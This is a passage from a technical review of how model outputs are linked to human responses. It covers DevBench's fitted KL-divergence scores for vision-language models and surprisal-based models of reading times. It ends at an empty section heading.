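The organisers of the second BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on small, child-scale datasets, used DevBench as the hidden test for models of images and text (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024). *ChineseDevBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a Mandarin benchmark that addresses the same question.

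### One β for all the trials in a task

A vocabulary trial gives the model one word and four pictures. The model computes a logit for each picture, which measures how well it matches the word. Write zᵢ for the logits on trial i and hᵢ for the shares of people who chose each picture. The fitted KL divergence over n trials is

D* = min over β of (1/n) Σᵢ KL(hᵢ ‖ softmax(β zᵢ)).

A numerical search finds a single β for all trials. The human choice shares are the first argument of the KL divergence, so a model is penalized most when it gives a very low probability to a picture that many people chose.

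In their appendix, Tan and colleagues call β a temperature, but it multiplies the logits, so it is an inverse temperature. Similarly, the training formula for the CLIP-style models in *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the similarities by a "temperature" that starts at 0.07. CLIP divides them by 0.07, which gives a starting multiplier of about 14. Anyone who reuses a published β should check whether the code multiplies or divides by it.

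### Why this is maximum-likelihood fitting

The calculation is the same as fitting a standard model of human choice. Suppose people choose option k on trial i with probability pᵢₖ, the value that softmax(β zᵢ) gives to that option. Psychologists call this a softmax choice rule, and economists know it as the conditional logit model. If N people respond on every trial, the log-likelihood of their choices is

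N Σᵢ Σₖ hᵢₖ log pᵢₖ.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of responses and changing the sign gives the average cross-entropy between the human shares and the predictions. The KL divergence is this cross-entropy minus the entropy of the human shares, which doesn't depend on β. So when every trial has the same number of responses, the β with the lowest average divergence also makes the human choices most probable. Otherwise the two fits differ slightly, because maximum likelihood weights every response equally and the DevBench formula weights every trial equally.

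Tao and colleagues used the same calculation to fit a temperature to vote shares. At the best β, the average logit of the options people chose equals the average logit that the choice rule predicts, but the two need not match on any single trial.

When two models are scored on the same human data, the human entropy cancels, so the difference between their scores is the difference in log-likelihood per response. With 200 responses, a difference of 0.065 nats means the data are about 400,000 times as likely under the better model as under the other.

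### What a single rescaling still assumes

Tan and colleagues name the calibration of the logits as a limitation of their method, and fitting β corrects only the overall scale. For a perfect score, the logits must still satisfy

ln(hᵢₐ / hᵢᵦ) = β (zᵢₐ − zᵢᵦ), for every trial i and every pair of options a and b.

Because the same rescaling applies to every item, equal logit gaps must correspond to equal human odds. If the right picture's logit is 2 higher than a wrong picture's on two different trials, people must prefer the right picture by the same odds on both.

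Suppose a model's logits for the two options differ by 2 on each of two items. People split 90/10 on the first item and 60/40 on the second. With β = 1, the model predicts 88/12 for both. The divergence is 0.002 nats on the first item and 0.254 on the second, an average of 0.128.

Any β gives the two items the same prediction because their gaps are equal. The best β is 0.549, which predicts 75/25, the average of the two human splits, and lowers the mean divergence to 0.063. If 100 people had answered each item, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.005, so the rest is a failure of the choice rule.

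The remainder depends on how the gaps vary between items. The table adds two other models that also rank the popular answer first on both items, so all three have the same accuracy:

| Logit gap on the 90/10 item | Logit gap on the 60/40 item | Best β | Predictions | Mean KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.39 | 0.81 | 0.500 | 90/10 and 60/40 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.549 | 75/25 and 75/25 | 0.063 |
| 0.81 | 4.39 | 0.159 | 53/47 and 67/33 | 0.164 |

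The predictions of the model in the top row are twice as sharp as people's choices, and β corrects this completely. The model in the bottom row has the same two gaps in the opposite order. Its best β is low because any higher value would make its predictions far too confident for the item on which people are divided.

People who guess also break the rule. Suppose 30% of children guess at random among four pictures on every trial, while the others know the word. The right picture then gets 77.5% of the choices for every word. If a model has a gap of 4 on one word and 8 on another, no single β can make it predict 77.5% for both.

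### The case for the fitted score

Despite this strong assumption, the method has clear advantages over comparing accuracies, because it takes account of which wrong answers people choose. Suppose 60% of children choose the hoe when they hear "hoe", 30% choose a rake, and 5% choose each of two unrelated pictures. One model gives exactly these probabilities. Another also gives the hoe 0.60, but gives 0.30 to one of the unrelated pictures and only 0.05 to the rake. Both models pick the hoe, so they have the same accuracy, but their fitted divergences are 0 and 0.31 nats. A uniform prediction would score 0.42. A developmental psychologist would want to measure this difference, since a child who confuses a hoe with a rake knows something about the word.

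Fitting β also corrects large differences in scale. Without it, a model such as CLIP could score badly just because its training allowed a large multiplier. There is hardly any risk of overfitting because β is a single number. With 77 trials and 50 responses to each, fitting β to pure noise lowers the score by only about 0.0001 nats on average.

DevBench also has a human baseline, which indicates how low a score can realistically be. Two samples of people never choose each option in exactly the same proportions, so a model should not be expected to score zero. Tan and colleagues score a randomly initialised model as a reference for poor performance.

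### Reading the scores against a uniform prediction

The formula has a built-in upper limit. At β = 0, every logit becomes zero and the softmax gives every option the same probability. The search can always choose this value, so a properly fitted model can never score worse than a uniform prediction. For a task with K options, the limit is

D* ≤ ln K − average entropy of the human shares.

The limit depends only on the human data, so anyone with the data can compute it before running a model. It also differs between tasks, so a divergence of 0.2 may be good on one task and close to worthless on another. In the example with splits of 90/10 and 60/40, the limit is 0.194 nats. The model with equal gaps has a divergence about two thirds lower than that, and the model with reversed gaps has one 15% lower.

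If the search allows negative values of β, a model that reliably ranks the wrong picture higher gets as good a score as one that reliably ranks the right picture higher. Restricting β to zero or more avoids this.

The limit helps to explain two odd results in DevBench. On word association, every model that Tan and colleagues tested scored 0.495, including the randomly initialised one. The formula gives identical scores if the best β is zero for every model. That would be natural for a random network but surprising for trained ones, whose word similarities are usually related to human associations. The scores would also be identical if the search failed to move β from its starting value, or if the scoring step didn't use the logits properly. These explanations are all inferences. Whichever is right, the task did not distinguish trained models from an untrained one, so Lin and colleagues dropped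 it from their own tests.

On Winoground, the scores in DevBench barely differed from the random model's. Lin and colleagues later ran the benchmark on existing models and on 16 kinds of model that they had trained themselves. Some learned from captioned photographs, some from videos, including BabyView, 863 hours recorded by cameras on young children's heads. As a control, they also trained models on captioned photographs after randomly reassigning all the captions. The table shows accuracy followed by the fitted divergence in nats:

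| Model | Looking-while-listening | Vocabulary | TROG | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance accuracy | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 100%, 0.032 | 95.8%, 0.191 | 65.4%, 0.538 | 69.9%, 0.226 |
| CLIP | 98.7%, 0.026 | 95.8%, 0.201 | 46.2%, 0.733 | 60.5%, 0.254 |
| CLIP-style, captioned photographs | 96.1%, 0.019 | 62.2%, 0.520 | 40.1%, 0.750 | 54.8%, 0.258 |
| CLIP-style, BabyView | 57.0%, 0.107 | 30.0%, 0.650 | 27.8%, 0.911 | 48.1%, 0.258 |
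| CLIP-style, shuffled captions | 52.2%, 0.085 | 24.9%, 0.742 | 24.4%, 0.908 | 50.4%, 0.258 |
| LLaVA-style, shuffled captions | 48.2%, 0.089 | 24.6%, 0.658 | 23.5%, 0.906 | 50.0%, 0.258 |

Fifteen of the 16 scored 0.258 on Winoground, and the other scored 0.257. Since the models trained on shuffled captions are among them, 0.258 is almost certainly the uniform limit. If so, the human shares have an average entropy of about 0.435 nats, equivalent to roughly 84% agreement on each item. CLIP improves on a uniform prediction by less than 2%. LLaVA-v1.6 improves on it by about 12%, but the other models in the table score within 0.004 nats of one another, too close to rank meaningfully.

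On the vocabulary task, the two models trained on shuffled captions both chose the right picture about a quarter of the time, which is chance level, but one scored 0.742 and the other 0.658. At most one of these scores can be the uniform limit, which is the score at β = 0. If the limit is 0.658, the fit for the first model missed its minimum, because β = 0 would have given a better score. If the limit is 0.742 or higher, the second model matched people's choices at least 0.084 nats better than a uniform distribution would, without having learned what the words mean. Its preferences among the pictures might partly match people's, or the two evaluations might have differed in some detail. Computing the limit from the human shares would show which score needs explaining.

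Combining the tasks can hide how close a model is to the uniform limit. Lin and colleagues convert each divergence to 1/(1 + D*), so that higher is better, and average the results with the correlations from two other tasks. CLIP scores 0.583 on this scale, and the LLaVA-style model trained on shuffled captions scores 0.474, although its correlations are close to zero. Nearly all of that 0.474 comes from predictions that are close to uniform. Dividing each divergence by the uniform limit for its task and subtracting the result from 1 would give a useless model a score of zero.

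Small differences in score are also hard to interpret because there are few trials. Lin and colleagues use 75 looking-while-listening trials (covering only 28 words), 77 TROG trials and 170 Winoground trials. They trained with three random seeds and report the spread, but that spread doesn't show how much a score would change with other words. Resampling whole trials, or whole words where a word appears in several trials, would give an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

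### SigLIP's vocabulary score

SigLIP scored 0.612 on the vocabulary task in DevBench, compared with 0.179 for CLIP-large. Tan and colleagues excluded SigLIP as an outlier. Its score is similar to those Lin and colleagues later measured for models trained on shuffled captions, so its fitted predictions were probably close to uniform.

SigLIP was trained with a sigmoid loss, which gives its logits a different scale and a large negative bias. These two differences don't explain its poor score, though the loss could still affect it in other ways. If the logits were just ten times too large, β would be ten times smaller and the score would be the same. The learned bias has no effect either, because it cancels in the softmax.

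The sizes of the gaps may also vary between trials in a way that doesn't match people, and a few extreme errors are enough to keep the fitted divergence high. Suppose people split 90/10 on each of ten items with two options, and a model prefers the popular answer by 4 on nine of them but the unpopular answer by 20 on the tenth. The best β for the nine items alone is 0.549, with a divergence of zero. For all ten, it is about 0.05. The model then predicts only 55/45 on the nine items it ranked correctly, and its mean divergence is 0.353 nats, barely below the uniform limit of 0.368, even though its accuracy is 90%.

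The search for β could also have stopped at too low a value. If a program uses raw similarities between −1 and 1, two pictures may differ by only 0.02, and matching a 90/10 split then requires a β of 110. With a β of 10, the predicted split would be 55/45. Some models need their text prepared exactly as in training, and a mistake there would distort the logits themselves.

These explanations are guesses, but they are easy to tell apart. Low accuracy would suggest damaged logits, a β at the edge of the search range would suggest a problem with the optimiser, and a few trials with huge divergences would suggest extreme errors. Until someone checks, the score of 0.612 is weak evidence that SigLIP understands words in a less humanlike way than CLIP. Excluding SigLIP was reasonable for comparing the other models, but its outlying score also suggests that the link between logits and choices may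 not suit every kind of model.

### Accuracy and similarity to people

Tan and colleagues found that models that perform better on a task tend to match human responses more closely. Part of this relationship follows from how the fitted divergence is calculated. Suppose 90% of people answer every two-option item correctly, and the gap between a model's scores for the two options is always the same size but sometimes favors the wrong one. The best-fitting β then makes the model's confidence equal to the share of human answers that agree with it. The fitted divergence therefore depends only on the model's accuracy. It is zero for a model that is always right, 0.146 nats at 90% accuracy, 0.316 at 70% and 0.368 at 50%.

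This simplified model predicts the Winoground results quite well. With 84% human agreement on every item, LLaVA-v1.6's accuracy of 69.9% implies a score of 0.221, and Lin and colleagues measured 0.226. CLIP's accuracy implies 0.248, and its measured score is 0.254. Neither model's logits seem to predict which items divide people beyond what its accuracy implies.

The vocabulary results show the same dependence over a wider range. Lin and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on photographs with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the captions shuffled. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 55.2%, 51.3%, 45.4% and 24.9%, while the divergence rose from 0.520 to 0.562, 0.595, 0.645 and 0.742. A model that gets more words right will therefore score as more similar to people who know those words, whether or not it learned them in a similar way.

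Comparisons at equal accuracy are more informative. CLIP and LLaVA-v1.6 both chose the right picture on 95.8% of vocabulary trials, and their divergences were nearly the same, at 0.201 and 0.191. On looking-while-listening, the more accurate model matched human choices slightly less closely. LLaVA-v1.6 was always right and had a divergence of 0.032, while the CLIP-style model trained on captioned photographs was right 96.1% of the time and had a divergence of 0.019. The test used 28 words, so that difference may not hold up on another set, but the fitted score is useful for detecting differences of this kind. When few models have matching accuracies, a researcher can predict divergence from accuracy and compare models on the part that accuracy doesn't predict, much as Minderer and colleagues did with the Brier score and NLL.

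### What refitting β for each age hides

DevBench also compares models with separate age groups, refitting β for each. Suppose that on every item, three-year-olds split 60/40, adults split 90/10, and a model has a gap of 2. The best β is 0.20 for the children and 1.10 for the adults, and the divergence is zero for both. By this score alone, the model is equally similar to three-year-olds and adults.

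The difference between the groups now appears in β instead of the divergence. If the β fitted to adults were also used for the children, the model would predict 90/10 for them too, and the divergence would be 0.311 nats. Refitting β makes sense if young children's inconsistency comes mainly from poor attention, because the comparison then tests whether the same items are hard for the model and the children. If the inconsistency reflects how well children know the words, refitting removes part of what the comparison was meant to measure. Publishing the fitted β for each age alongside the divergence would let readers see both differences.

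The uniform limit also changes with age. It is 0.020 nats for the 60/40 splits and 0.368 for the 90/10 splits, so a model that has learned nothing appears much closer to the younger group. Weak models that score lower divergences against young children therefore don't necessarily make childlike errors. The same worry applies to other measures based on KL divergence. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) estimate each model's distribution from repeated answers without fitting β. They report that on some tasks the smallest models best matched children of lower ability, and they present this as a replication of DevBench.

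To support a claim about childlike errors, a model should beat the uniform prediction for the young group by a clear margin. It should also match that group's wrong answers better than a prediction that gives the correct picture the same share the children did and splits the rest equally among the others. Suppose the correct picture is a hoe, and three-year-olds choose the hoe 40% of the time, the rake 40% and two other pictures 10% each. The uniform prediction scores 0.193 nats. Giving the hoe 0.40 and each other picture 0.20 scores 0.139. A model has to score below 0.139 before its score is evidence that it captures the children's preference for the rake over the other wrong pictures.

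### Are looking times choice probabilities?

In the looking-while-listening task, the human distribution is the share of time children spend looking at each picture, because they don't choose one. A child who looks at the ball for 73% of a trial may be certain which picture is the ball and still glance at the other one. Treating 73% as the probability of choosing the ball adds a second linking hypothesis to the one about logits.

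*Eye-Movement Suppression in the Visual World Paradigm* shows how far adults' looking can differ from their understanding. People heard language while looking at pictures, and some were told not to look at the pictures mentioned. With that instruction, the share of fixations on those pictures fell from 58% to 18%, too large a change if looking directly reflected what people had understood. Toddlers receive no such instruction, but their looking also depends on more than the word they hear.

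One influence on where people look is how eye-catching each picture is. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) notes that an earlier model of such experiments could not account for this visual saliency because it worked only from the words. Models that also take the pictures as input can in principle account for it, but a logit for how well a picture matches a word need not reflect how eye-catching the picture is.

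Researchers can separate the effect of the word from the attractiveness of the pictures if each picture appears both with its own name and with the other picture's name. Suppose children look at a dog 80% of the time when they hear "dog", and at a ball 60% of the time when they hear "ball". In log odds, the preferences for the named picture are 1.39 and 0.41. If the effects of word and picture add up, the word contributes the average, 0.90, and the dog's greater attractiveness contributes 0.49 in its favour. Without the difference in attractiveness, both shares would be 71%. A model with equal gaps on the two trials would match these adjusted shares exactly once β is fitted, but no value of β would make it match the original shares.

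Looking shares also tend to be less extreme than choices, which lowers the uniform limit. The highest looking-while-listening score in the tests by Lin and colleagues is 0.107, about what a uniform prediction would score if children looked at the named picture 73% of the time on every trial. CLIP scores 0.026 on this task and 0.201 on the vocabulary task, but the vocabulary task has a much higher limit, so the lower score doesn't show that CLIP predicts looking better than it predicts choices.

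The likelihood interpretation is weaker here too. A camera may record a child's gaze dozens of times a second, but successive frames nearly always show the same fixation, so treating every frame as a separate choice would make the data seem far more informative than they are. The fitted β is still a reasonable summary of average looking, provided that intervals come from resampling children and words. A β fitted to looking times shouldn't be compared with one fitted to picture choices, because it reflects both glances at the other picture and any difference in the scale of the logits.

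## Linking word probabilities to reading times

Readers slow down at words they don't expect. Psychologists measure this by tracking eye movements, or by self-paced reading, in which each key press reveals the next word. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001, attributes the slowdown to the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the context. In the standard version, reading time rises linearly with surprisal. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and a word with a probability of 0.01 has 4.61, so if each nat added 5 milliseconds, the less probable word would take about 20 milliseconds longer to read.

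### Surprisal as a change of belief

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same quantity from an assumption about how difficult each word is to process. Partway through a sentence, a reader assigns a probability to every complete structure the sentence might have. A structure includes all the words of the sentence and may also include their grammar and meaning. Each new word changes these probabilities, and Levy assumes that the word's difficulty is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones.

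Suppose a reader has seen "the girl saw the boy with a". The reader gives a probability of 0.15 to the girl looking through a telescope, 0.05 to the boy holding one, and 0.80 to sentences that continue with some other word. When the next word is "telescope", only the first two structures survive. Dividing their probabilities by their sum, 0.20, gives 0.75 and 0.25. Both are now five times as large as before, so

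KL(new ‖ old) = 0.75 ln 5 + 0.25 ln 5 = ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

The surprisal of "telescope" is −ln 0.20, which is also 1.61. The general proof has the same steps. Write Pₖ(S) for the reader's belief in structure S after k words, and w for the next word. Every surviving structure grows by the same factor, 1/Pₖ(w), so

KL(Pₖ₊₁ ‖ Pₖ) = Σ_S Pₖ₊₁(S) log [1/Pₖ(w)] = −log Pₖ(w).

The equality requires every structure to determine its words exactly, so that a new word either rules a structure out or is consistent with it. The reader must also update by the rules of probability, and nothing outside the sentence may change at the same moment. If somebody hands the boy a telescope just as the reader reaches the word, the probabilities of the two remaining structures no longer increase by the same factor.

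This KL divergence compares two states of belief in one reader, and a low value means an easy word. Its derivation doesn't involve language models. The fitted KL divergence of the previous section compares a model with a group of people, and a low value there means a good match.

Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because a reader's grammar can affect difficulty only through the word probabilities it produces. Two systems that represent sentences differently but give the same word probabilities therefore make the same predictions about difficulty, so researchers can test the theory without knowing how readers represent sentences.

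### A model's probabilities in place of the reader's

The theory concerns the reader's probabilities, which nobody can observe, so researchers substitute those of a language model. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) states the underlying assumption that the model's probabilities closely approximate the reader's. Ordinary calibration only partly supports this assumption, because it requires the model's probabilities to match how often words occur in text, and readers' expectations may differ from those frequencies. For example, a well-calibrated model can correctly predict the name of Elvis Presley's birthplace and therefore poorly approximate the expectations of a reader who doesn't know it.

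To test a model, researchers predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add the model's surprisals and measure how much the log-likelihood improves. In early studies, models that predicted text better also fit reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onward, which used larger models and far more training text. Words are more predictable to these models than to readers.

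### Reading times favour a higher temperature

If the problem is overconfidence, flattening the model's distribution should help. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2024), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, tested this by temperature scaling on four sizes of GPT-2. They used three collections of English reading times: Dundee, which records eye movements, and Natural Stories and Brown, which used self-paced reading. They tried temperatures from 1 to 10, and the fit improved in all 12 combinations of model and collection. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models:

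| Reading times | Best temperature (small, XL) | Improvement in fit (small, XL) | Improvement when rescaling only words of several tokens (small, XL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 2.75, 3.25 | 22.5%, 43.2% | 23.6%, 42.9% |
| Natural Stories | 2.5, 2.5 | 60.3%, 89.0% | 45.2%, 67.8% |
| Brown | 2.5, 2.75 | 13.7%, 24.4% | 9.2%, 5.5% |

The percentages are changes in a small quantity. For GPT-2 small on Natural Stories, surprisal improved the log-likelihood by 0.0044 nats per reading time at T = 1 and by 0.0070 at the best temperature. Individual reading times are very noisy, so even a good predictor explains little of their variation.

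GPT-2's text predictions were already well calibrated without this correction. The small model's ECE on the three collections was between 0.014 and 0.025 at T = 1, but rose to between 0.287 and 0.359 at the temperature that best fitted reading times. The largest model was better calibrated than the smallest on all three collections, yet fitted reading times worse. Poor calibration in the ordinary sense therefore can't explain larger models' poorer fit.

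Liu and colleagues also define a "human-likeness calibration error", the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the reader's, and report that it tends to grow with model size. But they approximate the reader's probabilities with those of the same model at its best-fitting temperature. The error therefore measures how much the fitted temperature changes the model's probabilities, and is not independent evidence about readers.

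### What the temperature adds

Liu and colleagues point out that temperature scaling changes some surprisals more than others. Consider two contexts in which the word that occurs has a probability of 0.8. In one, a single other word has the remaining 0.2. In the other, four words have 0.05 each. The surprisal is 0.22 nats in both, but at T = 2.5 it is 0.45 in the first and 0.84 in the second. The general rule for one token is

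surprisal at temperature T = (1/T) × original surprisal + (1 − 1/T) × H,

where H = log(Σ p^(1/T)) / (1 − 1/T) is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The formula follows from writing out the softmax. At T = 2.5, the new predictor is 40% original surprisal and 60% entropy.

Because the regression's slope is fitted, multiplying every surprisal by 0.4 would leave the fit unchanged, so all of the improvement must come from the entropy term. This improvement would appear if readers had flatter expectations, but also if they slowed down whenever the next word was hard to predict, whatever it turned out to be. Earlier work by Pimentel and others, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that Rényi entropy of an order near 0.5 predicted reading times better than ordinary surprisal did. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to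 an order of 0.4.

The entropy term also depends on how the model divides words into tokens. A word's surprisal is the sum over its tokens, so a word of three tokens gets three entropy terms. Suppose two words both have a probability of 0.01. One is a single token in a context with an entropy of 8 nats. The other has two tokens, with entropies of 8 and 4 nats. Their surprisals are equal at T = 1 but become 6.6 and 9.0 nats at T = 2.5. Rare and long words are more likely to have several tokens, and people read them slowly for many reasons.

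The data fit this account fairly well. When Liu and colleagues rescaled only multi-token words, they kept the whole improvement on Dundee and about three quarters of it on Natural Stories. On Brown they kept two thirds for the small model but less than a quarter for the largest, so token counts can't fully explain the improvement there. Names of people and places gained the most per word, but they are too rare to explain the overall gain. Weighted by how often each group occurs, multi-token words contributed 2.6 to 20 times as much as names did.

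Liu and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect. Readers may really underestimate rare words, the effect may be an artefact of tokenization, or readers may look more than once at words that happen to consist of several tokens. They suggest retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that contains every word in the reading texts. A check that needs less computation would use only single-token words and enter surprisal and entropy as separate predictors. If readers' expectations match GPT-2's probabilities flattened by a temperature of 2.5, the slopes for surprisal and entropy should be in a ratio of about 0.4 to 0.6.

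Sentence completions suggest the opposite. In a cloze task, people see the beginning of a sentence and write the next word, and the share who write a given word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models with at least 100 responses to each of 3,085 sentence beginnings. The language model Pythia-2.8B gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people wrote. Rescaling the model's probabilities to sum to 1 over the words people gave removed the gap only for the most common answers. Raising the temperature would usually widen the gap. Ilia and Aziz likewise found that GPT-2 came slightly closer to human next-word choices when they halved its temperature.

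Cloze responses may make expectations look more concentrated than they are, because a person who finds one word only slightly more likely than another may still always write the likelier one. But a temperature that improves the fit to reading times is weak evidence that readers' expectations are flat, because entropy and token counts can produce the same improvement.

### Why larger models fit reading times worse

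Oh and Linzen attribute the poorer fit mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3's training data contained up to 15 trillion. Such a model gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't expect it. In regressions on reading times, the probabilities that models gave to proper names predicted much faster reading than people showed, and the difference was greater for larger models. Work on the Pythia models found that the fit improved over the first 2 billion tokens of training and then declined.

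Language models and people also differ in short-term memory. A transformer can access every earlier word, so it can assign probabilities near 1 to the words of a repeated passage. People rereading the passage speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. Several studies improved the fit to reading times by restricting a model's access to earlier words or by making it favour recent ones.

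Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for both explanations as observational and preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary texts, in which nobody varied what readers knew or had to remember. They recommend measuring reading times for sentences about particular facts and asking the same readers whether they knew those facts. They also mention temperature scaling as a way to make predictions more diffuse, but a single temperature can't make "Tupelo" less probable while keeping "beans" just as probable after "spill the".

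Language models predict far too little difficulty for sentences such as "The old man the boat". Readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again when they reach the second "the". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time, then apply that rate to the misleading ones. If surprisal explained all the difficulty, the same rate would work for both. The paper examines the hypothesis that models assign lower surprisal because they keep track of more possible sentence structures than people do. If so, surprisal could still explain the difficulty, because the reader's own surprisal would be higher than the model's.

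*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) used models whose training data excluded the reading texts and concluded that leaked test passages do not cause the inverse scaling effect. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the effect in brain scans as well as in eye movements and key presses. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) gave transformers a memory that fades and found that their surprisals predicted reading times less well. This is evidence against the memory explanation and contradicts the studies that Oh and Linzen cite.

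Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. They point out that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and that the brain has to plan each eye movement more than 100 milliseconds in advance. The brain must therefore plan to leave a word while it is still processing the meaning of the previous one, so a full understanding of the context would often come too late to affect that decision.

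They tested this on the reading times of 470 people for 55 passages. Surprisal based on word frequency alone, or on one preceding word, correlated with reading time more strongly than surprisal based on two to four preceding words. They then followed ten Pythia models through training. In nearly every case, a model's surprisals correlated best with reading times at the stage when they most resembled these simple statistics. Frequent words also tend to be short, which could account for part of the correlations, but word length is a harder way to explain why the correlation and the resemblance peaked at the same stage.

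Levy had interpreted similar evidence differently in 2007. He suggested that the preceding word has an effect because its statistics correlate with the reader's more refined expectations, and cited a study in which the effect disappeared after tight control of cloze probability. The cloze results of Jacobs and Grobol can fit either view. Larger models matched people's completions better but predicted reading times worse, and simple five-word statistics matched completions poorly. People completing a sentence have time to use the whole context, but readers may not have that time before their eyes move on.

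If Michaelov and Levy are right, adjusting the temperature cannot fully correct a large model's surprisals, because the model draws on information that readers have not yet used. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) examines the model's internal processing instead, and reports that the depth at which the model resolves a word also predicts reading time.

### Probability or its logarithm

Researchers dispute whether reading time increases linearly with surprisal. If reading time were linear in probability, a fall in a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.40 would slow readers as much as a fall from 0.11 to 0.01. If it were linear in the logarithm of probability, the second fall would slow them almost 11 times as much as the first (2.40 nats against 0.22).

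Studies based on language models have mostly supported a logarithmic relationship between word probability and reading time. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) used the best of 30 models for its data and found that reading time rose almost linearly with surprisal. Flexible curves fitted no better than straight lines, except when people were reading a text for the first time to find particular information. But Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) used cloze probabilities and found that self-paced reading times and picture-naming times were linear in probability.

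Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Is the relationship between word probability and processing difficulty linear or logarithmic?*, suggest that linear and logarithmic results can both be right, because cloze and model probabilities measure different things. Cloze probability is the share of people who complete a sentence with a given word. The researchers used both kinds of probability to predict the N400, a brain response that is larger for less expected words. Raw cloze probability predicted it better than log cloze probability did, but for a recurrent neural network, log probability was the better predictor. The network's surprisal (negative log probability) also predicted cloze probability better than its raw probability did. If cloze probability falls linearly as surprisal rises, a response that is linear in one is also linear in the other. That relation can't hold for very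 unlikely words, because cloze probability can't fall below zero and surprisal has no upper limit.

Cloze data also cannot measure the low probabilities at which the two theories differ most. With 100 respondents, words with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 will usually both have a share of zero, although their surprisals differ by 4.6 nats. Oh and Linzen estimate that separating two such words reliably would take many millions of participants. Language models provide probabilities in this range, but these are also the ones most likely to differ from the reader's.

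Other theories predict that reading times rise faster than linearly with surprisal. Suppose a reader guesses structures at random, in proportion to their probability, until one fits the next word. A word with a probability of 0.2 takes 5 guesses on average, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes 100. The average number of guesses thus grows exponentially with surprisal. *The Cost of Information* (Hoover, 2024) develops algorithms of this kind and reports support for a faster-than-linear rise.

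The shape of the curve relating reading time to surprisal depends on the model as well as the reader. Suppose reading time is exactly linear in the reader's surprisal, and three words have surprisals of 2, 4 and 8 nats for the reader but 2, 3.5 and 5 for a model that gives rare words higher probabilities than the reader does. Reading time then curves upward when plotted against the model's surprisals. A model that overestimates the surprisal of unlikely words can also make a curved relationship look straight, as Hoover illustrates. A straight line for one model therefore doesn't establish that reading time is linear in the reader's surprisal, unless separate evidence shows that the model's probabilities match the reader's.

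### Surprisal or divergence between beliefs

Hoover also questions whether surprisal is the right quantity, even with the reader's exact probabilities. Levy's equality needs every structure to determine its words. If what the reader is trying to infer is the intended meaning, this fails, because a writer can express one meaning in several ways or make a mistake. In general,

surprisal = KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs) + R,

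where R is the average surprisal that the word would still have for somebody who already held the new beliefs. Hoover calls R the reconstruction information. It is never negative, so the change in belief is at most as large as the surprisal. Hoover proposes that difficulty depends on the change in belief alone and calls this divergence theory.

For example, if someone bets that a fair ten-sided die will show 5 and it shows 8, the surprisal of the 8 is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. But the player cares only about whether the bet won, and the probability of losing has risen from 0.9 to 1, a divergence of 0.11 nats. The other 2.19 nats concern which losing number came up.

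Typing errors can distinguish surprisal theory from divergence theory. Suppose that in the earlier example, "the girl saw the boy with a", the next word is "telescpoe", an error that writers make once in every thousand times they mean "telescope". The surprisal is now 1.61 + 6.91 = 8.52 nats. If the reader recognises the intended word, their beliefs about the girl and the boy change exactly as they would with the correct spelling, by 1.61 nats. Surprisal theory therefore predicts a very large slowdown, while divergence theory predicts about the same reading time as for the correct spelling. Both theories predict that an unexpected but correctly spelled word with the same surprisal will be hard to read if it changes the meaning. Hoover ran a self-paced reading experiment on such typing errors, and lists how easily people process them among the facts that surprisal can't explain.

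A misspelled word may still take longer to read for visual reasons, so both theories allow some slowdown. The test is whether it is much smaller than the slowdown for a real word of equal surprisal.

Reading times for misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat" are harder to explain with divergence theory. Surprisal computed from language models already underpredicts the difficulty of these sentences, and the change in belief can't exceed the surprisal. Hoover has two ways to predict more difficulty. Difficulty may rise faster than the divergence, as it does when a reader guesses, or the reader may start from a provisional distribution that differs from the old beliefs. If the old beliefs gave the correct structure a probability of 0.05, accepting it changes belief by 3.0 nats. If the reader starts from a provisional distribution that gave it only 0.001, the change is 6.9 nats. Unless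 some other measurement fixes the provisional distribution, a researcher could choose one to fit almost any reading time.

Divergence theory also lacks the convenience of the causal bottleneck. Surprisal needs only word probabilities, which a language model supplies. Computing a change in belief requires a list of possible meanings and a probability for each, and researchers would have to show that those probabilities also match the reader's.

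## Choosing and testing the link between model outputs and human responses

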